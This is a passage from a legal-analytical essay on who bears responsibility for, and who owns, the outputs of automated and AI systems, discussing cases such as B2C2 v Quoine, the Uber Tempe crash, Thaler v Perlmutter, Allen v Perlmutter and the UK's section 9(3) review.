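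Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), arguing against both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Tigard argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. They report that Köhler compares autonomous machines to trained dogs, whose users are responsible for them except in real accidents, while Königs doubts that anyone has shown when gaps occur or why they matter. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher would sometimes welcome a gap, because some decisions are wrong whichever way they go and handing them to a machine may spare people a burden.

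Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think that those who deny the responsibility gap are playing down a real problem. They object in particular to the view that a machine's errors are accidents if its overall risk is low. They say an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for the wrongs they commit. This objection isn't convincing, because the employee is a person who could have acted better, and there may be no such person when a model with a very low error rate makes a mistake.

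Their own solution is to make the user responsible. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely in society, so it acts under a right lent by the user, who must answer for the result. They expect users to then demand safer machines from manufacturers. That might work for an army or a hospital, but a pharmacist has little influence over how a distant developer trains its model, and even less knowledge of it. The user may therefore deserve less blame than anyone else in the chain.

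### Thirteen trades in Singapore

Courts first faced a narrower version of the problem in contract law, when judges in Singapore had to decide whose knowledge counts if two computers make a contract while no one is watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers could trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that generated these offers. The program stopped placing new orders, and the old ones ran out over the next six days.

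On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the nearly empty list of orders that two customers could no longer cover their loans. The customers, a firm called Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had both borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency. To repay the loans, the software automatically bought ether with bitcoin at the best available price.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had written its software. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange and would have failed if there were none. Boonen had therefore given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, after first trying a much higher price and then 50. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 it would have received at the market rate. The exchange had sold around 3,000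 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned about 13.5.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which makes a contract void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In Singapore a court may also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake, provided it behaved unconscionably. But no human at B2C2 knew about these trades when they took place.

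In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the Singapore International Commercial Court resolved this by looking at what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant part of the software. The judge compared the software to a kitchen blender, which does mechanically what a cook would otherwise do by hand. The relevant knowledge there is that of the cook who fills and starts the blender. The programmer, Boonen, had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely, but did not believe that only a mistaken trader would accept it, so Quoine's defence failed. The judge also listed seven precautions that would probably have saved Quoine, including an alert when its own program stopped working and a block on abnormal prices.

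Quoine appealed to the Singapore Court of Appeal and lost on the contract claim by four judges to one (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020). The majority agreed that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, but extended the period considered up to the moment of the contract. If Boonen, or whoever was running the program, had learned of the fault on the exchange and left the program on to profit from it, that would have counted against B2C2. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and meant to take advantage of it. The programmer need not have foreseen the particular mistake. Even on that test, there was no evidence against Boonen. The majority also thought that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about any term of the contracts.

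Quoine had asked the judges to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor that night, where nobody would have agreed to such a price. The majority found this artificial because the traders had chosen to deal through algorithms and had not reserved a right to review the results.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. He thought the answer was obvious because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", objected that the majority had considered Boonen's beliefs in the abstract, long before the trades, and ignored the state of the market when they took place.

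Both courts limited their rulings to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that was "creating artificial intelligence" and might be said to have "a mind of its own". The Court of Appeal also used "deterministic" to mean that the software does just what someone programmed it to do and cannot develop its own responses. Boonen's program fit both descriptions, but a trained model may fit only the first. A model with frozen weights and no random choice between outputs can return the same answer to the same input every time, although nobody wrote the answer. It is therefore unclear whether the courts' rule covers such a model or whether the judges left that question open.

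Suppose B2C2 had used a model trained in simulated markets, which had learned to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever the list of orders was empty because this was profitable. No programmer would have chosen the price or had any reason for it. On the majority's approach, B2C2 would probably keep the money, since nobody there knew that the model did this. Firms would then gain some advantage by not studying their models too closely. The majority's test limits this advantage, because it includes what the programmer ought to have known and anything the firm found out later. B2C2 would find it hard to claim ignorance if its test results showed that the model made most of its profit when an exchange broke down.

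Mance's test would need no change, since it doesn't depend on who set the price or why. But traders could not be sure that a completed sale was final, and might already have sold the bitcoin to someone else by the time a court undid the sale. Mance thought judges could refuse to undo a trade where that would hurt an innocent third party. His approach looks like the better one for learned systems, though Singapore's courts have not adopted it.

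### The backup driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, and told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Prosecutors charged Vasquez rather than the people who had designed the car.

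DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide that September, two and a half years after the crash. They said a phone had distracted Vasquez. Vasquez had told investigators that this was not true, and pleaded not guilty. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, considered the driver's inattention the main cause, but said Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers also contributed.

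In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison. KTNV reports that under the plea agreement the offence would become a misdemeanor if Vasquez completed the probation. Prosecutors charged neither Uber nor anyone who had designed the car or organized the tests.

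The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had only limited control. Porter and colleagues later described a similar idea, the "liability sink".

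Vasquez bears some of the blame, because watching the road was the job and an attentive driver might have braked. But people are bad at staying alert while a machine does nearly everything correctly for hours, and Uber's managers had decided to rely on one person to do so. They controlled that decision in the sense that Matthias required for responsibility. The case also suggests that Matthias was wrong about what happens in practice when a complex machine does harm. He expected a search for a responsible person to find nobody. Prosecutors in Tempe readily found someone, though they may have been wrong to stop there.

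### Making the machine a legal person

If no human can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does, one might hold the machine itself responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, following a report by one of its members, Mady Delvaux. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways to deal with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. A long-term option was to treat the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. The resolution did not change the law, since only the Commission could propose legislation.

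More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed legal personality for robots in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They said that the idea overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing model of legal personality fitted. If robots had the status of human beings, they would acquire human rights, such as the right to dignity. If they had the status of companies or trusts, people would still have to direct them, so the law might as well deal with those people.

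Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made a fuller case against legal personhood for robots in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, since companies are legal persons and have no feelings. They objected to the likely consequences. People could arrange for an electronic person to carry the liabilities while they kept the profits. Anyone it injured would face a defendant that might own nothing and that no court could usefully punish.

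The pharmacy example shows this. If the dosage assistant were a legal person with £50,000 in its account, a patient with a claim for £2 million would recover a fortieth of it. Parliament could require the assistant to carry insurance, but the pharmacy or the developer would have to pay the premium, because the assistant has no other source of income. Parliament could get the same result by requiring the developer to insure. Legal personality would add only a limit on how much the developer could lose, which would favour the developer over the patient.

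Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that AI could be held legally responsible. Law is a human construction, in Waltermann's view, and need not wait for philosophers to decide whether a machine is a "real" agent. To the objection that people would use the machine to avoid responsibility, Waltermann replies that a legislature could make both the machine and the humans responsible. This answers the objection, but if the humans remain liable for the full amount, the injured person gains little from being able to sue the machine as well.

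Waltermann has a better example in German contract law. If a software agent breaks a contract, the agent isn't liable because it has no legal capacity to act, and its operator may avoid liability by showing that they broke no duty of their own. The other party then bears the loss. A legislature could fill this gap by treating the agent's acts as the operator's, without creating a new kind of legal person. The European Parliament had moved away from electronic personality by October 2020, when it stated in a further resolution that AI systems have no legal personality. The English expert statement of July 2026 likewise holds that AI cannot itself be liable.

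## 2018 to 2026: American rulings that an author must be human

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, wanted officials to recognize a machine as the maker of a picture. He asked the U.S. Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image made by a system he had built called the Creativity Machine. According to the appeal judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Thaler listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". Millett dates the application to 19 May 2019, while other accounts put it in late 2018. Thaler also tried to name a machine as the inventor on British patent applications, and he seems to have wanted a ruling on the principle.

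The Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler agreed that an AI had generated it autonomously, but argued that the human-authorship requirement was unconstitutional and that opinions "from the Gilded Age", such as the 1884 ruling on Sarony's photograph, could not settle a question about computers. The Office's Review Board issued the final refusal in February 2022.

Thaler did not say until he was in court that he had given the machine instructions and directed it. In 2023 the federal district court in Washington refused to consider this claim because he had told the Copyright Office something different. It called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" and ruled against him. The appeal therefore concerned a picture to which, by Thaler's original account, no human had contributed anything creative. Such pictures must be rare, since someone usually has at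 least an idea of what they want.

### What the Copyright Act assumes about authors

The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author". Millett, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 March 2025, inferred the meaning from what the Act provides for authors:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
- Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
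- When an author dies, the right to end earlier transfers of the copyright passes to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren.
- An owner who transfers a copyright has to sign something.
- Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile.
- The authors of a joint work must intend to merge their contributions, and machines do not intend anything.
- Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, which have owners and need repair.

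Millett recognized that some of these points are weak on their own. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote copyrighted books although the law did not let them own the copyright. But Millett argued that the provisions taken together make little sense if an author can be a machine, because the Act refers to an author's widow and a machine cannot have one.

Millett also relied on the Copyright Office's written rules, which had required a human author since 1973, and on the CONTU commission's view of computers as instruments. The court inferred that Congress used the word "author" in its settled sense in 1976. CONTU's final report shows what experts thought at the time, but Congress could not have read it in 1976 because it was not published until 1978.

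Thaler also argued that the Creativity Machine had worked for him. Under the Act's rule on works made for hire, an employer counts as the author of what its employees create, which is how a company can be an author. The Review Board had answered that Thaler and the machine had no contract, and the district court had answered that the machine never had a copyright for him to acquire. Millett reasoned from the Act's wording that an employer "considered the author" takes the place of the human who created the work, and that the rule covers only "original works of authorship", which a human must have made. This seems right, because Thaler was asking for something close to section 9(3) of the British Act, which names an author for works without a human author, and the word "considered" is hardly enough for an American court to infer such a rule.

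The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, which could limit Congress's ability to copy the British rule. It also did not decide how much of a work a person may leave to AI, or whether Thaler himself was the author because he had built and used the machine, an argument he had given up before the Office. Millett stressed that people can have copyright in works they make with AI, and that the author could be the person who "created, operated, or used" the system.

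In Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit*, Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, said the Copyright Office was making policy beyond its statute. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the appeal ruling in place, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' note *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court did not rule on the merits, so another appeals court could still disagree, though none has so far. Other courts had already refused to treat a monkey or a spirit as an author.

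The argument from the Act's wording doesn't depend on how the machine works. If Ertel had named his newspaper-grid program as an author, he would have lost in Washington for the same reasons as Thaler. The historical argument is tied more closely to programmed systems, because CONTU thought a computer did only what someone directed it to do. But the court used CONTU only to show what "author" meant in 1976, and that meaning need not change just because CONTU's description of computers is out of date.

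### A comic whose pictures have no author

Kristina Kashtanova claimed authorship of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, having written the text and made the pictures with Midjourney, a service that generates images from a written description, or prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the comic, then reopened the case when it learned how Kashtanova had made the pictures.

On 21 February 2023 the US Copyright Office cancelled the registration and replaced it with a narrower one. Nixon Peabody's *US Copyright Office limits registration for AI-created Zarya of the Dawn* (2023) reports that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the selection, coordination and arrangement of the text and pictures, but not of the pictures. A rival publisher who copied whole pages would therefore infringe copyright, but anyone could print a single Midjourney picture on a mug. The Office accepted that Kashtanova's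 own edits to a picture might have qualified for protection.

Kashtanova had arrived at the pictures by trial and error, using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The Office replied in a letter, quoted by the blog Internet & Technology Law, that the "significant distance" between what users ask of Midjourney and what they get meant that users were not the "master mind" behind the images. Tech Policy Press' *Potential Implications of US Copyright Office Determination on AI-Generated Work* gives the example of a picture for which Kashtanova asked for dark-skinned hands holding an old photograph, but did not control the hands' shape, how they held the photograph or what it showed.

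The Office also wrote that users do not control the process "because it is not possible to predict" the picture in advance. Kashtanova's lawyers criticized this in Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* for treating control and prediction as the same thing. Their criticism is reasonable, because a street photographer photographing a crowd crossing the road can't know where every face will be but is still considered the author of the picture.

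### Why prompts alone are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office had moved away from that position by January 2025, when it published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report on whether AI outputs can have copyright. It wrote that what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome", and concluded that prompts alone do not give enough control with "current generally available technology".

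The Copyright Office starts from a rule older than computers, that copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself. The author is generally the person who turns the idea into a fixed expression. American courts had applied this to people who commission work from others. In one case, a man who gave a printer a set of maps and directions so exact that the printer only had to carry them out could be the author. In another, a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do but took no part in the coding was not an author. The Office thinks that someone who writes a prompt is more like the woman.

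The US Copyright Office tested a detailed prompt on Google's Gemini. It asked for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, and added a long string of terms about lighting, focus and composition. The picture included the cat and the pipe, but not the highly detailed wood the prompt requested. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, pose or facial expression, so the model supplied them. It also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When officials ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat. Some services also rewrite a user's prompt before generating anything, which makes the link between the user's words and the picture even less direct.

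The U.S. Copyright Office did not think that revising a prompt hundreds of times makes the user an author. Hard work alone doesn't earn copyright in the United States, as the Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory, and each new prompt produces another result that is left partly to chance. Some people who commented on the Office's plans argued that a user becomes the author by accepting a picture, a theory known as authorship by adoption. The law professor Daniel Gervais disagreed, comparing the user to a shopper who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. The shopper did not paint it, even though it matches the shopper's idea.

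Other academics disagreed about detailed prompts. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person is the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy suggested that a prompt might be enough if it contributed expression and not just an idea. The Office accepts that a prompt can contain expression, but says that today's systems don't let the user control how that expression is turned into output, though this could change. *(Hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) criticizes the authorities for never having stated how much human input they required. The 2025 report doesn't set a threshold either, and calls for a case-by-case inquiry.

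According to the report, using AI as an aid, for example to remove a crowd from a film scene or to outline a novel that the author then writes, doesn't affect copyright in the finished work. People can also protect their creative changes to an output and their arrangement of several outputs, as in Kashtanova's comic.

Material that a person made and put into the system can count too, if it is still visible in the result. Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses growing from it and gave the drawing to an image generator, with a prompt asking for a realistic cyborg woman. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the human drawing still visible in it, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. It excluded the realistic lips and the lighting. Starting from one's own material does not guarantee registration, however. In December 2023 the Review Board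 refused *Suryast*, which an applicant had made by having an AI system apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen is asking a court to reject the Office's view of prompts. In 2022 Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art competition at a state fair, and applied to register it that September without mentioning AI. The Office found out about the AI from press coverage. An examiner can't necessarily tell from a picture how someone made it, so the system relies heavily on applicants to be honest.

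Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four pictures. He asked for variations on one of them, picked his favourite result, enlarged it, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another AI program. He would not disclose the prompts, saying this might be like "explaining a magic trick", and described only what they covered, such as the scene, tone, colours, composition and period style.

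The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He wanted copyright in the whole picture and sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he asked for judgment without a trial on 25 August 2025, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a supporting brief nine days later.

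Allen mainly argues by comparison with a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. A photographer can be the author of a picture that a machine produced without having planned everything in it. He argues that the law requires only a spark of creativity, and that luck and accident have never prevented copyright. He cites a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the court remarked that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result as his own. Allen says the picture reflects his conception because he chose the scene and its elements and refined them over hundreds of attempts.

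The government replied on 16 January 2026 with its own request for judgment, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It agrees that authors may use machines and that randomness is "not itself a bar" to registration. But it argues that Sarony won because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and the light, and that Allen described nothing equivalent. Even a photographer's rights cover only what the photographer contributed. In one case, a court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The response also distinguishes Allen from the engraver, whose slip was in his own engraving, because Allen wants to adopt expression that came from Midjourney.

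Much of the government's evidence comes from Midjourney's documentation at the time, in which the company advised users to keep prompts short and warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. In one example, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green pitchers with different shapes and eyes. The government also points out that there is no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how the system handled the last one. Each time, he could only accept the whole picture or try again.

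The government has the stronger argument about the comparison with a camera, at least for Midjourney as it worked in 2022. When a photographer moves a lamp, the picture changes in a definite way, while the words "soft light" fit thousands of different pictures. Allen also weakened his case by keeping his prompts secret, because no one can compare them with the picture. A very detailed prompt might have made the case closer, although the government says Midjourney would still have filled in many major elements.

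No ruling appears to have followed. Law360's page, current in June, listed nothing after January 2026, and there is no sign of a decision since. The judge may avoid the larger question. The court reviews the Office's decision on the evidence the Office had, and could uphold it simply because Allen would not disclaim any AI material. The government argues that if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for the Office to reconsider.

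### What the control test depends on

Many users of programmed generators would also fail the control test. Suppose that a designer draws 10 owl-shaped pitchers, 12 pairs of eyes and 8 glazes, and writes a program that combines them at random into any of 10 × 12 × 8 = 960 pictures. A customer types "owl pitcher" and receives one of them. The customer supplied only an idea, and everything visible came from the program, so the customer isn't the author, even though the program was never trained. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office says that how someone uses a system matters, not the system's inherent characteristics.

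The designer, however, has a good claim, because the drawn shapes are visible in every pitcher, just as Kashtanova's drawing is visible in *Rose Enigma* and Jones's cue was visible in the pool game. If a model trained on photographs of pottery replaces the program, the customer faces the same test as before, but there is no longer a designer who drew the eyes and might pass it. The developer chose the photographs and the training method, but that doesn't amount to choosing how a particular owl looks.

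Writing the program is not always enough to make someone the author of its output either. The International Trademark Association, commenting on the Office's plans, gave the example of a program that fills each pixel with a random colour. The Association thought the result obviously had no author, even though a person wrote the whole program. Ertel's newspaper grids are a harder case. He devised the procedure that produced the letters, but American copyright doesn't protect procedures, and he did not choose the letters in any particular grid. An American court applying the Office's test might well have decided against him, whereas the English judge thought the answer was easy.

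Unpredictability matters less than the *Zarya* letter suggested. Midjourney starts each picture from random visual noise, which it generates from a number called a seed. A user who fixes the seed and repeats the prompt gets a nearly identical picture. The user can predict the second picture almost exactly, but has no more control over how the owl looks than before. The painter Jackson Pollock could not have predicted where every drop of paint would land, but the Office considers him an author because he chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to apply them. Twelve different owls from one prompt are useful evidence that the prompt left a lot undecided, but it would have left just as much undecided if Midjourney had returned the same owl twelve times.

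The test therefore depends mainly on who chose the expression, which makes Allen's case difficult because he did choose something. His 624 prompts produced about 2,500 pictures, not counting variations. Picking one of them supplies log₂ 2,500 ≈ 11.3 bits of information, about as much as answering 11 yes-or-no questions. Courts don't measure authorship in bits, and Allen also used what he saw to rewrite his prompts. Still, 11 answers would settle little about the figures, dresses and lights in an elaborate scene. A photographer adds no more by picking one frame from a contact sheet, but has already chosen where to stand and when to press the shutter.

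Newer tools could change the answer. The government told the Colorado court that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit an existing picture in plain English. Suppose Allen had used one to make a dress red, then move the lamp left, then remove the third figure, and the model had kept every earlier change. After 600 such instructions, he would have decided a great deal of what the picture shows, much as the man with the maps did through his printer. Each instruction might be only an idea, but the Office could no longer say that he was just rolling the dice again.

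## 2020 to 2026: Britain reconsiders copyright in computer-generated works

In the US Copyright Office's view, someone who types a short prompt and gets a picture back has no copyright in it, because the machine determined most of what the picture shows. In Britain, the same picture might still have a legal author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a work without a human author is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". No court had applied this provision to a trained system when ministers began to review it in 2020. They consulted on it twice and proposed removing it in March 2026.

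### Who arranged for the picture?

In a hypothetical case, one firm spends £50 million training an image model on a billion captioned pictures. A second fine-tunes the model on 3,000 botanical drawings. A third runs the adapted model on its servers and sells subscriptions at £10 a month. A subscriber types "watercolour poster for a village flower show", and a stranger prints the resulting poster on tea towels. If those seven words are too few to make the subscriber an author in the usual sense, anyone who wants to stop the stranger must rely on section 9(3).

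The firm that trained the model did by far the most work, and the poster could not exist without it. It is the nearest equivalent to David Jones, whom the court in *Nova v Mazooma* treated as the author of the frames in his pool game. The provision's original purpose also favours the firm. Lord Young told the House of Lords in 1987 that he wanted people to invest in AI "with confidence", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the section is about arrangements for "the work", which is this poster, and the firm finished training the model before anyone planned the flower show. If training were enough, the firm would own every picture its model made, which would be like a camera manufacturer owning every photograph taken with its cameras.

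The firm that fine-tuned the model can at least point to the poster's petals, which resemble those in the 3,000 drawings it picked for that style. But everything the adapted model draws has the same style, so this firm has little more to do with this particular poster than the first firm does. It would have a better claim if the flower show had paid it to adapt the model for the show's posters.

The host resembles a film company in some ways. It pays for the computers, chooses the settings and may rewrite the subscriber's prompt before the model receives it. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2022), a consultation paper first published in October 2021, compared the section 9(3) test to the test for identifying the producer of a film or sound recording, and called it "reasonably clear". But a producer usually decides that a particular film should be made,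 whereas the host decided nothing about this poster. Like a studio that hires out its stage and lights, it would have served any other subscriber the same way.

That leaves the subscriber, who decided that the poster should exist and what it was for. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thinks the person who entered the prompt will "usually" be the author under section 9(3), though it doesn't explain why. The subscriber typed only seven words, which may seem too little to count as arranging anything, but did so to get a picture, and used other people's equipment to make it. That purpose distinguishes the subscriber from the player of Jones's pool game. Kitchin held that the player had undertaken none of the necessary arrangements, even though the player set off every frame. The player wanted to pot a ball, and the frames were a by-product.

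For most pictures, the subscriber seems to have the best claim, mainly because of the words "the work". *Nova* doesn't settle the matter, because Jones had both drawn the pictures and written the rules. Several parties share the labour on the poster, and nobody drew the flowers or wrote a rule for placing them.

The answer may also change if nobody types a prompt. If a poster shop sets up a software agent that generates 50,000 designs overnight from a list of village events, the shop has presumably made the arrangements, although no one there asked for any particular poster. The law firm Proskauer, commenting on the 2026 report, lists autonomous agents among the cases where ownership really matters but the government gave no answer.

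### Originality when nobody made the choices

Even if the subscriber made the arrangements, there may be no copyright to own, because copyright protects an artistic work only if it is original. The test for originality has become stricter since *Nova*, when English judges required only enough skill and labour. Arnold (2023) explained in *THJ v Sheridan* that a work must now be its "author's own intellectual creation", which means the author must have made free and creative choices that give it a "personal touch". The EU's Court of Justice laid down this test in 2009, and English courts still follow that court's rulings from before the end of 2020 as far as possible.

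*THJ* was a dispute between former business partners. In 2009 Andrew Mitchell wrote a program that takes market data about options, a kind of financial contract, and displays it in tables beside a graph of the risk. Daniel Sheridan, who taught options trading in Chicago, used the program in his classes until the two fell out. Mitchell's company sued over charts Sheridan had shown online two days after losing his licence. It argued that Mitchell was their author under section 9(3) because he had written the software. Sheridan replied that the charts weren't original, and that if they were, their author under that section was the user, who chose which option to display and over what period.

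This case could have been the first full contest between a developer and a user under the section. The trial judge accepted that both had contributed to each chart, but thought it was "predominantly the result of the computer algorithms written by Mr Mitchell". In the Court of Appeal, Sheridan no longer disputed that Mitchell was the author if the charts were original, so the court did not have to choose between them.

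Arnold found that the trial judge had used the old test, but that Mitchell passed the new one as well. Mitchell had decided where to put everything on a crowded screen, and which fonts and colours to use. Some components came from a library, but he had arranged them, and nobody at the trial challenged his evidence that the "look and feel" was his own. Arnold considered the creativity low, so only a close copy would infringe.

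Mitchell's choices were visible in every chart, whatever data the user selected, so he seems to have been an ordinary human author. But his lawyers had claimed both that the charts were his intellectual creation and that he was their author under section 9(3), which applies only if there is no human author. Nobody asked the court to resolve the inconsistency between these claims.

The flower-show poster has nothing like Mitchell's layout, because neither the firm that trained the model nor the subscriber decided where the tulips should go. The European test therefore strengthens Goold's objection to section 9(3), since a work without a human author can hardly be its author's own intellectual creation. The skill and labour of building a model arguably counted under the old test, but a personal touch is much harder to find in a picture that no person shaped.

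The government accepts that there appears to be a contradiction, but thinks a court is unlikely to hold that section 9(3) can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. The UK Government's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024) mentions two possible solutions. Parliament could drop the originality requirement for these works, or it could treat a generated picture as original if an identical picture by a human would have been. The second option would protect nearly every generated picture, because almost any of them would be original if a person had made it.

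A user would do better to claim ordinary authorship, because the copyright would probably last longer. If section 9(3) applies to a poster made in December 2026, the copyright expires at the end of 2076. If the user counts as the human author, is 30 at the time and dies at 85, it lasts until the end of 2151. *THJ* suggests that a court might not require much creativity, and Arnold pointed out that even a simple portrait photograph can be original.

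In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's summary, a Chinese court held that Liu had infringed Li's copyright by sharing an image that Li had generated with an AI tool and posted online. The court reasoned that Li had determined certain details of the image through the prompts. China has no equivalent of section 9(3), so Li could win only as an author in the ordinary sense. The US Copyright Office would probably have found that the prompts left too much to the machine. An English court could take the Chinese view and still keep the copyright narrow, as Arnold did with the charts, so that it covered reposting the same image but not making a similar one. That would help someone who had worked on the details of a picture, but probably not someone who had typed seven words about a flower show.

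### The machine that Thaler called an inventor

British patent law has no equivalent of section 9(3). Stephen Thaler, who later lost in the American courts after naming a machine as the author of a picture, applied for two British patents in October and November 2018. He said that a machine called DABUS had made both inventions by itself and that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS. The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Lord Kitchin, who had decided *Nova* as a High Court judge, gave the judgment.

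Under the Patents Act 1977, the inventor is "the actual deviser of the invention". Kitchin held that this must be a natural person, meaning a human being. A company can obtain a patent, for example as the inventor's employer, but its right must come from a human inventor. Thaler had named no human inventor, so he had nobody from whom to acquire a right.

Thaler also relied on the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. He argued that the owner of DABUS likewise owned whatever it devised. The UK Supreme Court rejected the analogy because accession applies to tangible things produced by other tangible things, whereas an invention is a concept and a description of how to use it. The court's distinction seems right, because any number of people can use an idea at the same time, so the law can leave it without an owner, whereas only one farmer can keep a calf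 and the law has to decide which.

The ruling is narrow. The patent office had to take Thaler's account of the facts as true, so nobody investigated whether DABUS had invented anything on its own. Thaler never claimed to have made the inventions himself with DABUS as a tool, and Kitchin said that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had. The judges did not consider whether the law should allow patents for inventions that machines devise. The ruling also did not depend on DABUS being an AI system, since a machine running rules that a person wrote isn't a natural person either.

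### From keeping the provision to proposing its removal

In 2022 the government decided against bringing copyright into line with patents. Its consultation of 29 October 2021 had offered three options for computer-generated works: keep the protection, remove it, or replace it with a shorter right of perhaps five years. The consultation, which also covered patents and data mining, drew 88 written submissions. On 28 June 2022 ministers announced in the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP* that they would not change the law. They had seen no evidence that the protection was harmful, and thought it was too early in the use of AI for a proper evaluation. Some respondents said they used the provision, but none gave specific evidence of it.

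When the next consultation opened on 17 December 2024, generative AI was much better and far more people were using it. Ministers had kept copyright protection for computer-generated works in 2022 because nobody had shown that it was harmful, but they now preferred to remove it unless respondents showed that it was useful.

The argument for removing section 9(3) is partly economic. Copyright gives people an incentive to create things that others could copy cheaply, but a computer needs no incentive, and generating one more picture costs almost nothing. Computer-generated works were expensive to produce when Parliament passed the Act. Its supporters also had weather maps and statistical data in mind, but a separate database right probably protects those now. The government points out that the United States and China attract more investment in AI without a similar provision, although this is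 weak evidence because they differ from Britain in many other ways.

Many artists and writers added that only human work deserves copyright, and that generated works compete with theirs. The first point is a moral view that people may reasonably hold. The second is a less persuasive reason for removing protection, because a picture that anyone may use for free could be harder to compete with than a copyrighted one. One argument for keeping protection is that businesses may be more willing to adopt AI tools if they can own the output. LexBlog also notes that removing it could make British law differ from that of other countries with similar provisions.

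The government received 11,520 responses to the whole consultation, but fewer than half answered the questions on computer-generated works. Of the online respondents who did, 78% opposed keeping the current protection. On a separate question, 87% thought the law should be clearer. Only 34% answered a question about how removing the protection would affect their own organization, and 41% of those expected a negative effect, which is about 14% of everyone who could have answered.

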